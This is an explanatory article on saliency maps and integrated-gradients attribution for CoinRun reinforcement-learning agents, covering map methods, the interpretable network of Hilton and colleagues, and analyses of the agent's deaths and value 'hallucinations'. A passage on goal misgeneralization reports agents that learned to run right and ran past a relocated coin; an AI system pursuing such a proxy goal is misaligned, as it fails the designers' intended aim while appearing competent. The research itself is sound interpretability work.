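# Saliency and attribution analysis of what CoinRun agents see

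## The game, the agents and the maps

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI built in 2018 to test reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The game generates its levels at random, and in each one the agent has to run and jump from the left end to a coin at the right end. A saliency map marks the regions of the agent's observation to which a chosen output of its neural network is sensitive. Attribution divides that output into positive and negative contributions. Researchers have made both kinds of picture for CoinRun agents to find out which things on the screen affect the network's output. It is harder to determine whether these pictures also show what goal the agent is pursuing.

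### CoinRun and its two versions

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) because most researchers at the time trained and tested their agents on the same levels, and so could not tell whether an agent had learned a game or memorised it. CoinRun generates each level from a number called a seed, and there are 2<sup>32</sup> seeds. Each level has a difficulty from 1 to 3, which governs how many sections it has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. With the better of the paper's two main network designs, agents trained on 100 levels solved about 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. The gap shrank to about two percentage points with 4,000 training levels and to less than one with 8,000.

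In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level and the coin is always at the far right, though the layout between them varies. Along the way are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, crates, platforms, and deadly chasms. A level ends when the character collides with an obstacle, collects the coin, or reaches the thousandth time step. The coin brings a fixed positive reward and is the only source of reward. The character earns no points for progress, and dying carries no penalty beyond the loss of the coin.

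At each step the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on its own character. The image shows only part of the level, so the coin appears only near the end of a run. Until then, the agent has no coin to respond to and gets closer to the reward by heading right.

A single still image also doesn't show how fast the character is moving, which a platform player needs to know. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues added this information by painting two small squares in the top left corner of the image, whose shades encode horizontal and vertical velocity. Agents learned faster with the squares than with several frames at once or a memory.

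A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) rebuilt CoinRun as one of the sixteen games in Procgen Benchmark, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They dropped the squares, which by their account makes the game significantly harder, and by default their agents still get one frame and have no memory. Anyone comparing maps from different studies has to know which version the agent played. In the original, a bright patch in the top left corner may well mean that the network is using the speed shown there, but this can't be the explanation in the Procgen version because it doesn't show the speed.

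### One network, two outputs

The agents are actor-critics. A convolutional network takes in the image and outputs a policy (the actor), which gives the probability of each available action, and a value function (the critic), which estimates future discounted reward from the current observation. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers usually train the two with shared parameters rather than as separate networks, especially when the input is an image. Features learned for one output can then help with the other, but the two objectives differ in scale and can conflict when they train the same encoder.

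The usual training method is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed as a simple and stable way of improving a policy in small steps. The agent plays for a while and records what happened. For each action the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, meaning how much better things went than the critic had predicted, and then makes actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less so. With $r_t(\theta)$ as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

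$$\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

The clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio outside a narrow range around 1 (0.8 to 1.2 when $\epsilon = 0.2$), to keep one batch of experience from ruining the policy. When the actor and critic share a network, the full objective also penalizes the critic's squared prediction error and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

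The critic matters a great deal during training. The advantage is a weighted sum of terms of the form

$$\delta_t = \text{reward}_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In CoinRun the reward is zero at every step except the one on which the agent touches the coin, so everywhere else the learning signal is simply the rise or fall of the critic's own estimate. With the standard CoinRun settings, the term for the coin itself enters the advantage of an action fifty steps earlier with a weight of about 7%. The critic's estimates do most of the teaching.

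The critic is used only during training. At run time, the program draws each action from the policy's probabilities, so deleting the value output from a finished agent would not change how it plays. A map of the value function shows what affects the critic's forecast, which may differ from what affects the character's actions.

The forecast has an unusually clean meaning in this game, which is part of its appeal. If the coin is worth $c$ and the agent will collect it after $T$ more steps, or never, then an accurate critic outputs

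$$V(s) = c \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the agent gets the coin}\}\big].$$

The value divided by $c$ is roughly the probability that this agent, playing as it does, will finish the level, discounted for the time it will take. Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999 because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps per level. For an agent certain to succeed, this scaled value would therefore be about 0.95 at the start of the shortest levels and about 0.61 at the start of the longest. The value can rise because success has become more likely or because the end is closer. A tall wall that appears only at the end of levels is good evidence that the end is close.

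### How to make a map

All the methods below are ways to examine how one chosen output $f$, such as the value or the score for one action, depends on the parts of one image. They differ in what they do to the image.

The plain gradient does the least. It assigns to each pixel $x_i$ the derivative

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes slightly. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, present it as the slope of a straight-line approximation to the network around the current image. It is cheap and its definition is exact. It is also hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blame this on the kind of change a gradient describes: nudging every pixel along the gradient tends to lead away from anything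 that looks like a real frame of the game. Nobody much cares what would happen if the coin were a shade more orange. The interesting question is what would happen if it were not there.

Perturbation saliency, which Greydanus and colleagues proposed, comes nearer to that question by blurring one patch at a time. Write $I$ for the image, $A$ for a blurred copy of the whole image, and $M$ for a soft round mask centred on the pixel $(i,j)$. The altered image is

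$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the picture is blurred near $(i,j)$ and intact elsewhere. The saliency of that location is half the squared change in the output:

$$S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2,$$

and for the policy, half the squared distance between the two lists of action scores (the numbers from which the network computes its probabilities). Repeating this on a grid, every five pixels in their experiments, fills in the map. They chose a blur because a grey square would add edges and colours of its own, to which the network might respond. Two properties matter for CoinRun. Squaring throws away the sign, so good and bad news look alike. And the mask in their Atari work had a standard deviation of five pixels, which on a 64-pixel frame would probably smear a coin together with the wall beside it.

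Object masking works on things instead of patches. Iyer and colleagues found the objects in an Atari frame by template matching (sliding a small reference picture across the image until it fits), painted each one over with the background colour, and recorded the signed difference

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a),$$

where $s_o$ is the frame without the object and $Q$ estimates the future reward from taking action $a$. An actor-critic has no $Q$, but $V$ or an action score can stand in for it. A positive $w$ marks an object whose presence raises the estimate. These maps look far more legible than gradients, though legibility has its limits. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to judge whether a set of object maps from Ms. Pac-Man belonged to the clip they had just watched; they were right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

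Attribution to a hidden layer divides the output among that layer's units, for instance by integrated gradients, and then shows each unit's share at the corresponding place in the image.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) also lists maps drawn from attention mechanisms, in which the network itself computes weights over the image. The basic methods had not changed much by 2025, when *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covered pixel maps, object maps and a method that weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by importance, sums them and keeps the positive part.

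### One frame, drawn four ways

An example with invented numbers shows how the maps would differ. Near the end of a level, a buzzsaw is just ahead of the character, followed by the coin and then the end wall. The critic puts the value at 0.80, taking the coin as worth 1. Painting out the coin would lower this to 0.76, painting out the wall would lower it to 0.74, and painting out the saw would raise it to 0.90. To keep the arithmetic simple, blurring an object in this example has the same effect as removing it, and each blur touches only one object.

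| Map of the value | Coin | End wall | Buzzsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Scattered pixels of either sign | Scattered pixels of either sign | Scattered pixels of either sign |
| Perturbation | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 |
| Object masking | +0.04 | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Hidden-layer attribution | Probably a positive patch | Probably a positive patch | Probably a negative patch |

Because the perturbation map squares each effect, the saw looks more than six times as important as the coin, although its effect on the value is two and a half times as large. The map also doesn't show that the saw lowers the value.

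If the output is the policy's score for jumping right instead of the value, the map changes. The saw, which lowered the value, would presumably raise this score, since a saw ahead is a reason to jump. The coin might have no effect if the agent would run right anyway. Because the same frame and network give different maps for different outputs, a map is close to useless without a note of which output it explains.

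### Three things a map might show

People who publish saliency maps usually also draw conclusions from them about the agent. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating this inference in a fixed form: a concept is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. An experiment could then contradict each link. For CoinRun, it helps to separate the claims that a concept is salient, that the agent has learned a certain representation, and that it has a certain goal, which replaces the behaviour in their scheme.

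A perturbation map comes close to directly measuring whether the network responds to a region, because it shows how the output changes when the pixels there are altered. However, the network may not behave normally on altered images, which the game would never draw.

The claim that *the network represents this object* means that something inside the network tracks coins as such, wherever they appear in the image and whatever surrounds them. A map of one frame cannot establish this, because it would highlight the same place if the output depended on a patch of yellow or on the corner where the coin meets the wall. Telling these possibilities apart requires many frames and preferably a look at the hidden layers.

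The claim that *the agent pursues this object* is about what the agent would do if the object were somewhere else. In the invented frame, the coin raises the value, but this doesn't show that the agent pursues the coin, because the wall raises the value too and nobody would conclude from the table that the agent pursues walls.

An agent may pursue a proxy goal instead of the coin, meaning an aim, such as moving right, that coincides with the rewarded one during training but diverges from it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes this using reward functions. The designer rewards $R$, and another function $R'$ correlates with $R$ on the training levels but much less, or even negatively, in new conditions. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of $R'$ in such conditions, unlike ordinary failure, in which an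 agent on an unfamiliar level gets stuck or falls into a chasm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler to learn than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. When they placed the coin at random, their CoinRun agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that just runs right collect the same reward on the same levels. Either agent's critic can use a visible coin as evidence that the level is nearly won, so the maps for both agents should mark the coin as a positive sign.

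## How attribution to a hidden layer works in a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) divided a CoinRun agent's value estimate among the units of a hidden layer instead of among pixels. Each contribution then corresponds to a location on the screen and a kind of object. They used the resulting maps to explain individual deaths and misjudgements, and checked some of their findings by editing the network's weights. The maps' reliability depends on several choices, starting with which network is analysed.

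### A network simplified for inspection

The agent played the original 2018 version of CoinRun, with the two velocity squares in the corner. Hilton and colleagues trained it with PPO for around 2 billion time steps, about eight times the 256 million that Cobbe and colleagues used in their main experiments. They kept the standard settings, except that they ran four times as many copies of the game in parallel, which seemed necessary for their smaller network to reach the same performance. They gave the agent no memory. With memory, a decision can depend on earlier frames, and a map would have to cover those too. The network has ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the scores of the actions, three of which do nothing.

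The starting point was the convolutional network from *IMPALA* (2018), a paper about training across many machines. This was the better of the two main designs in the 2018 CoinRun study, and *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) still describes it as widely used for agents that learn from images. According to *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020), the network has three consecutive blocks, each with a convolution, a max-pooling step that shrinks the image, and two residual blocks. A residual block adds its input back to its output, so information can skip the layers inside it.

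Hilton and colleagues changed this design, hoping to make it easier to interpret without noticeably hurting the agent's performance. They cut the number of convolutional layers to five and used more dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer, to leave room for non-visual processing. They give the original number of convolutional layers as 12, which seems to count only those inside the residual blocks; *Impoola* (2025) lists five convolutions per block, which would make 15. They also removed the residual connections so that all information has to pass through every layer, because a map of one layer would miss any information that bypassed it.

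The remaining changes deal with how pooling, which merges neighbouring units into one, affects gradients. When pooling windows overlap, some units feed two windows and others only one, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the picture. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, had found this pattern in GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, and cancelled it out afterwards. They also replaced the true gradient of max pooling, which all goes to the strongest unit in a window, with a gradient shared among the units in proportion to their activations.

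In the CoinRun network, neither repair is necessary. The windows are two units wide and move two units at a time, so they never overlap. And in place of the maximum, each window outputs the L2 norm of its four activations,

$$p = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i} = \frac{a_i}{p},$$

whose gradient is already proportional to each activation. The finished agent failed about one level in 200, so the simplifications can't have cost it much.

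### Why the maps use layer 2b

The table lists the five convolutional layers. Pooling follows each one except 2a, and dense layers of 256, 512 and 10 units come after the last. The grid sizes are calculated on the assumption that each convolution pads the edges of its input, as is usual. The last column is calculated from the filter and pooling window sizes.

| Layer | Filter | Channels | Grid of positions | Part of the 64×64 screen behind one unit |
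|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7×7 | 16 | 64×64 | 7×7 |
| 2a | 5×5 | 32 | 32×32 | 16×16 |
| 2b | 5×5 | 32 | 32×32 | 24×24 |
| 3a | 5×5 | 32 | 16×16 | 42×42 |
| 4a | 5×5 | 32 | 8×8 | Up to the whole screen |

A channel is one detector that the network runs at every position of the grid. Layer 2b has 32 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, so it produces 32,768 activations, one for each detector at each position.

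Hilton and colleagues chose 2b because they found the other layers much harder to interpret. Features in lower layers seemed to be mostly memorized colour configurations, and those in higher layers seemed to combine objects in ways that were hard to decipher. In 2b, many features matched single objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. The level generator varies objects and their positions, and the researchers suspected that this was connected to the features they found in 2b. They later tested this by training agents on fewer levels.

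The low number of convolutional layers mattered more here than any of the other changes. The object features were concentrated in layer 2b of the network with five convolutional layers, but in a network with more, they were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable features.

The table also shows that a unit in 2b draws on a patch of screen 24 pixels across, which is wide enough to include a coin and part of the wall beside it. A "coin" unit may therefore depend on more than the coin.

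### Dividing the value among the units

Write $A(x)$ for the activations of layer 2b when the agent receives the image $x$, and $F$ for everything the network computes from those activations to the value. Then

$$V(x) = F(A(x)).$$

The task is to give each activation $A_i$ a share of the value. The simplest way, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used for their image classifier, is to multiply each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

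$$A_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(A(x)\big).$$

This would be exact if $F$ were linear. In a real network, the gradient at the final activation may be very different from the gradients at points between zero and that activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The paper attributed outputs to inputs such as pixels and words, and Hilton and colleagues applied the same formula to a hidden layer.

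The idea is to turn the whole layer up gradually, from zero to its actual activations, and keep account of what each unit adds along the way. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 and set the layer to $\alpha A$, which traces a straight line from 0 to $A$. By the chain rule, the value changes along this line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha A) = \sum_i A_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha A).$$

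Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(A) - F(0) = \sum_i \; A_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha A)\, d\alpha.$$

The left side is $V(x) - F(0)$, and each term on the right is the attribution of a single unit. The attributions add up to the change in value because they are parts of one integral, which equals that change by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Hilton and colleagues compare $F$ to the height of a landscape, where each attribution is the height gained by moving in one direction and their sum is the total height gained.

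A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so they averaged the gradient at ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$:

$$\text{attribution}_i \approx A_i \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\Big(\frac{k}{10} A\Big).$$

The same method works for an action's score, but Hilton and colleagues focused on the value. A positive contribution to the value is "good news" about reaching the coin, and a negative one is "bad news".

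### An example with one unit

Suppose the layer has a single unit, and the value rises with its activation up to 1 and then stays flat, so $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$. The activation is 2. Compared with an activation of 0, the unit has raised the value from 0 to 1, and it is the only thing that could have done so. But at $a = 2$ the function is flat. The gradient is 0, and gradient times activation gives

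$$2 \times 0 = 0.$$

With integrated gradients, the activation climbs from 0 to 2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the climb and 0 for the second, so its average is one half, and the attribution is

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1,$$

which is the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function, in a slightly different notation, to show that plain gradients can assign nothing to the one input that made the difference. Saturation of this kind could easily occur in CoinRun: once a coin detector is active enough for the critic to be confident, more activation may change nothing.

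Ten steps can also give an inaccurate total in this example. At the first four points, the activation is below 1 and the gradient is 1. At the fifth, the activation is exactly 1, where the function has a corner and the software uses a gradient of either 0 or 1 by convention. At the other five, the gradient is 0, so the total is either 0.8 or 1.0, depending on that convention. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer, and they advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. Captum's *Layer Attribution*, a current set of software tools for this analysis, uses 50 steps by default. Ten is fairly few, but the function is probably easier to integrate from 2b than from the pixels because fewer layers lie between 2b and the value.

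Gradient times activation amounts to taking one step, at $\alpha = 1$. *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a later analysis of a different type of agent, describes its attributions as a single-step version of Hilton and colleagues' method. One step is enough when the output is a plain sum of contributions.

### What the contributions are relative to

The attributions explain $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the network's actual output and what it would output if every activation in layer 2b were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a starting point at which the output is close to zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the output itself. The CoinRun network doesn't meet this condition, since Hilton and colleagues report that $F(0)$ is of the same order as the agent's average value.

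In an invented example, suppose $F(0)$, the critic's value when the layer has no activity, is 0.90. On a frame where the value is 0.95, the contributions add up to +0.05, perhaps +0.08 from a coin and −0.03 from a saw. On a frame where the value is 0.85, they add up to −0.05, although the agent is still very likely to win. Most of the value comes from the baseline, which the map doesn't show. "Bad news" means that the frame's value is lower than the value for a layer with no activity. The game would probably never produce such a layer, since there is nearly always some floor or wall on the screen.

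The straight path is also a choice. Any smooth path from 0 to $A$ yields contributions with the same total but may divide that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that always gives equal shares to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. This requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how best to divide an effect that several features produce only in combination. Researchers still propose alternatives, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

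The derivation also has a technical gap. It assumes that the gradient exists along the path, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this can fail in networks with maxima and ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input). For example, the function $\max(a_1, a_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Replacing max pooling with L2 pooling removes one source of this problem from the CoinRun network, but the network still has ReLUs.

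Integrated gradients gives two networks the same pixel attributions if they compute the same function of the image, even if their internals differ. Attributing to layer 2b instead of pixels also loses this guarantee, because two agents could compute the same value for every frame but divide the work between their layers differently. This is acceptable because the aim was to learn how this particular agent works, but the map describes one trained network and may not apply to another.

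*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun using two other methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each with its own drawback. Standard Grad-CAM maps show only positive values, so a map of the value function would leave out the saws and enemies that lower it. LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer under special rules, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give different pixel attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

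### From 32 channels to a few features

For each frame, the method so far produces 32,768 signed numbers, far too many to look at. Summing the channels at each position would give an ordinary heat map that doesn't distinguish kinds of object, and summing over positions would discard their locations. To keep both, Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to reduce the 32 channels to a handful of features.

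They first sampled a few thousand observations, spaced well apart, from the agent's play and computed the attributions for each. They then arranged the attributions in a table $M$ with one row for every position in every observation and one column per channel, so that each row records what each channel contributed at that position. With 3,000 observations, $M$ would have about three million rows and 32 columns. The table doesn't record which rows are neighbours on the screen, so NMF can group channels only by how they behave together.

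NMF accepts only numbers that are zero or more, and attributions can be negative. The researchers got around this by splitting the table into its positive and negative parts and stacking one on top of the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \max(M, 0) \\ \max(-M, 0) \end{pmatrix} \approx W H.$$

If three channels contribute 0.03, −0.01 and 0 at some position, the upper half gets the row (0.03, 0, 0) and the lower half the row (0, 0.01, 0). The algorithm looks for two smaller non-negative tables, $W$ and $H$, whose product approximates the stacked one. Each row of $H$ is a feature, a set of weights for the 32 channels, and $W$ records how strongly each feature is present in each row. Because the positive and negative parts share the same columns, one feature can have positive attribution at some positions and negative attribution at others. Hilton and colleagues note that they could instead have put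 the two parts side by side, which would have doubled the columns and allowed a feature to specialize in one sign.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had used NMF similarly, but on one image at a time, with a new set of groups for each. Factorizing thousands of frames together gives features that mean the same thing throughout the game, so a colour on the map can stand for buzzsaws in every frame. Olah and colleagues had also pointed out that the question determines whether to factorize activations, which show what the network detected, or attributions, which show what produced its present output.

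For the CoinRun agent, the first four features from factorizing activations responded to short left-facing walls; the velocity squares or the left edge of the screen; long left-facing walls; and the left ends of platforms. Factorizing attributions into four features instead gave buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. NMF algorithms usually minimize squared error, so the largest numbers dominate the result. Walls and platforms are on almost every frame and can activate their detectors strongly without changing the critic's forecast much. Multiplying by the gradient shrinks those numbers, leaving the things that affect the forecast.

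With either method, most features were close to a single channel, so in this network NMF mostly picked out the channels that mattered and combined them little. The features are therefore less arbitrary than they might seem, because they correspond to detectors already in the network.

To draw the map, the researchers gave each feature a colour and laid it over the frame, with positive and negative contributions in separate pictures. The contributions are very concentrated. In one example frame, after the reduction to features, the ten combinations of position and channel with the largest contributions made up more than 80% of the total, ignoring signs. Single dots would be hard to compare, so in the full version of the interface the researchers spread each contribution over nearby positions. A larger blob therefore means a stronger effect, but its outline doesn't show the shape of what the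 network responded to. The interface shows what the chosen features don't capture as a separate residual, which can be large on unusual frames.

### Putting names to the features

NMF gives each feature a list of weights but no name. To find out what a feature responds to, Hilton and colleagues searched their sampled observations for the positions where it was most active and displayed the patch of screen around each, called a dataset example. They limited how many patches could come from the same position, for variety, and then wrote the labels by hand.

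Some of the 16 features the researchers got from activations were easier to label than others. One is labeled "Coin", another "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and a third "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?", where the question mark is part of the label. The researchers caution that a few patches, each with little context, may not fully represent a feature.

Picking the examples that a feature responds to most strongly can mislead. If a feature responds mainly to platforms, and a little more when there is also a buzzsaw, its top examples will all contain buzzsaws. For example, every dataset example for the "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature has a buzzsaw, but in the published interface the feature often responds to platforms without one.

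Unlike objects in a photograph, which can appear anywhere, the agent is always in the centre of a CoinRun frame and its speed is always shown in the top left corner. One channel can therefore respond to unrelated things in different parts of the screen. To show this, Hilton and colleagues made a second version of the display, a mosaic with the same layout as the screen. For each position in the grid, they found the observation that activated the feature most at that position and placed the patch there, again limiting how often they reused an observation. Patches are transparent where even the strongest response is weak.

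For the coin feature, the left half of this mosaic is mostly transparent because coins never appear in the left half of an observation. The exception is the top left corner, where the feature responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when it is white, meaning that the agent is moving right at full speed. So a feature that anyone would label "Coin" from its strongest examples also responds to fast movement to the right.

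Every patch in both kinds of display comes from the ordinary game, where the coin is always at the end of the level, so neither display can show how the feature would respond to a coin in the middle of a level.

### Why synthesized images failed

Feature visualization could in principle separate the coin from its usual surroundings. Instead of searching through existing frames, it starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image along the gradient to make a chosen unit more active. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that such images can separate what causes a unit to respond from what often accompanies the cause. Their images from GoogLeNet showed recognizable fur, eyes and balls. If the coin feature had produced a clear image of a coin with no wall, that would have been evidence that it detects the coin itself.

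Hilton and colleagues got featureless clouds of colour from the CoinRun agent. Only the first layer, which does little more than compare neighbouring pixels, gave images comparable to those from GoogLeNet.

Some failure of this kind is normal. *Feature Visualization* explains that without restrictions on the image, the process finds noisy patterns that excite the unit strongly but never occur in real pictures. Researchers therefore add restrictions, and a common one is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Hilton and colleagues tried larger and smaller shifts. Rotation and scaling suit CoinRun less well, since the game never tilts or resizes its picture. The clouds also tended towards extreme colours such as pure red or white. A penalty on first-layer activity made the extreme region smaller, but the images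 were no easier to read.

They then tried two other optimization objectives, but neither helped. The first used the directions found by NMF instead of single channels. The second optimized an image so that its activations resembled an exaggerated version of those from a real frame, which is often an easy way to get a first readable picture from a network.

Finally, they retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated object graphics, tried adding noise to the training images, and briefly tried adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Nothing they tried noticeably improved the pictures.

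Their explanation is that CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns, so the network can recognize an object from a small configuration of pixels that happens to be reliable in this game. This shortcut works on every frame the agent will meet, but its behaviour is unpredictable on other images, and gradient-based synthesis searches mostly among those. A synthesized image may therefore activate a coin detector without having anything in common with a coin.

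This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the way attribution concentrates on a few positions, and a network would plausibly learn no more than it needs. The network's pooling was designed to avoid one known source of noisy gradients, so that source is probably not the main cause. Retraining on random graphics counts somewhat against the explanation, since more varied objects should have made simple shortcuts less reliable. The researchers reply that simple shortcuts could solve even the modified game, and that visual variety may have to be judged by what the task demands.

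A stronger restriction is to allow only images that a second network, trained on the game, can generate. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, applies this approach to a CoinRun agent. An unfinished draft, *Saliency as causality*, describes a related method that trains a recurrent network to simulate the game, so that gradients can run back through both the agent and its environment over many time steps. Images made this way should look more like CoinRun. But *Feature Visualization* warns that with a learned restriction, it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained only on levels with the coin at the end may well draw the wall even if nothing in the agent's network calls for it.

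## What inspection of the trained agent found

The researchers who trained the agent and named its features then watched it play with the maps laid over the screen. Their interface worked like a video player and also showed the network's outputs and the action sampled at each step. A user could pause just before the agent died and see what had been raising or lowering the forecast.

In the four-feature version, the contributions mostly had the signs a player would expect. Coins raised the value, while buzzsaws and enemies moving left lowered it. The researchers give no usual sign for "agent or enemy moving right". Its sign is hard to predict because the feature responds both to the character heading for the coin and to an enemy that could kill it.

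### Three deaths

The agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers examined a few of these failures step by step and could usually work out what had gone wrong. They published three examples, which they describe as cherry-picked.

In one failure, the agent was in mid-air when a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent steered too far to the right, and the saw came back into view too late for the agent to avoid it.

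Another death involved the controls. Pressing up makes the character jump only after the next action that isn't up, and pressing down immediately after up cancels the jump. But down also makes the character step off a box. The agent pressed down while standing on a box and stepped off onto an enemy. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to delay a jump.

In the remaining case, the agent jumped towards a platform that then dropped below the bottom of the screen. The agent didn't move far enough to the right while in the air, and missed the landing.

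The researchers trace many failures to the agent's lack of memory. This explains the hidden saw and the missing platform fairly well. The explanation depends more on the network's design than on the maps, because an object outside the image can't affect the output of a network that receives only that image. It is less certain that the agent would have steered differently if the object had stayed in view. Redrawing the frame without the enemy and comparing the action probabilities would answer that.

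The explanation of the box death is weaker because it assumes the agent pressed down for a reason. That is possible, since the game draws the character differently when it is about to jump, and even a network without memory could respond to that. But the researchers say that unlucky draws from the policy often contribute to failures, so the key press may have been chance. Replaying the same moment a hundred times would show whether the agent usually presses down there.

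The three examples also don't show how common each problem is. When the researchers ran the agent on 10,000 levels, it failed 0.73% of them: 0.37% by hitting buzzsaws, 0.28% by hitting enemies, and 0.08% because of several objects or something else. Buzzsaws therefore caused about half of the failures, but nobody has reported how many of those buzzsaws were behind an enemy.

### Two objects that weren't there

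The researchers also searched for moments when the critic's forecast was wrong. They used generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO uses during training to score each action against the forecast. With $\delta_t$ as the one-step difference defined earlier, the score is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, as in training. An unusually high or low score means that either something unexpected happened or the forecast was off.

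A mistake that lasts one frame stands out clearly in these scores. Suppose the value goes from 0.95 to 0.98 and back to 0.95, the forecast is otherwise accurate, and the small discount can be ignored. The middle frame scores −0.03 because the value falls immediately afterwards. The frame before it scores

$$0.03 - 0.95 \times 0.03 = 0.0015,$$

because the rise and the fall almost cancel out. The lowest score therefore falls on the frame with the mistake. If the value dips for one frame instead, that frame gets an unusually high score, as if the agent had just done something very well.

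The researchers found a couple of frames with what they call hallucinations, where the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network responded to it as a coin. For an agent certain to finish the level, a value of 95% corresponds to being about 51 steps from the coin, and 98% to about 20, so the false coin raised the value about as much as being 30 steps closer to the real one would have.

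The wall may have contributed to this mistake, since the receptive field of a unit in layer 2b can include both a coin and the wall beside it. The same shape in open space might have had no effect, but one frame isn't enough evidence to confirm this.

In the other case, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one time step. The grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the researchers attribute most of the drop to the character because the negative blob around it was larger. If the whole drop reflected danger rather than a longer journey, it would correspond to a nearly 10% additional chance of dying.

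Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. But layer 2b feeds the policy as well as the value, so a false object that stayed on the screen longer could have changed what the agent did.

This search works best for sudden errors. If the critic slightly overestimates the value throughout a level, its estimate never jumps, and each $\delta_t$ stays close to zero. The two hallucinations are therefore weak evidence of how often the forecasts are wrong.

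### Maps that behaved strangely

Some of the maps were odd even when the agent played normally. In one example frame, ten of the 4,096 combinations of position and feature (four features on a 32 × 32 grid) made up more than 80% of the total contribution. This concentration makes a map easy to read, but it also means that the interpretation of a whole frame can depend on a few grid positions.

In the same frame, the buzzsaw feature contributed positively at one position and negatively at the position next to it. The researchers' best guess is that when things tend to appear together, the network splits their effect in unexpected ways. Someone looking only at the positive contributions could conclude that saws raise the critic's estimate of future reward. Adding up neighbouring contributions before interpreting their sign is safer, though even the sum may be misleading if the network has split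 the effect between two different objects.

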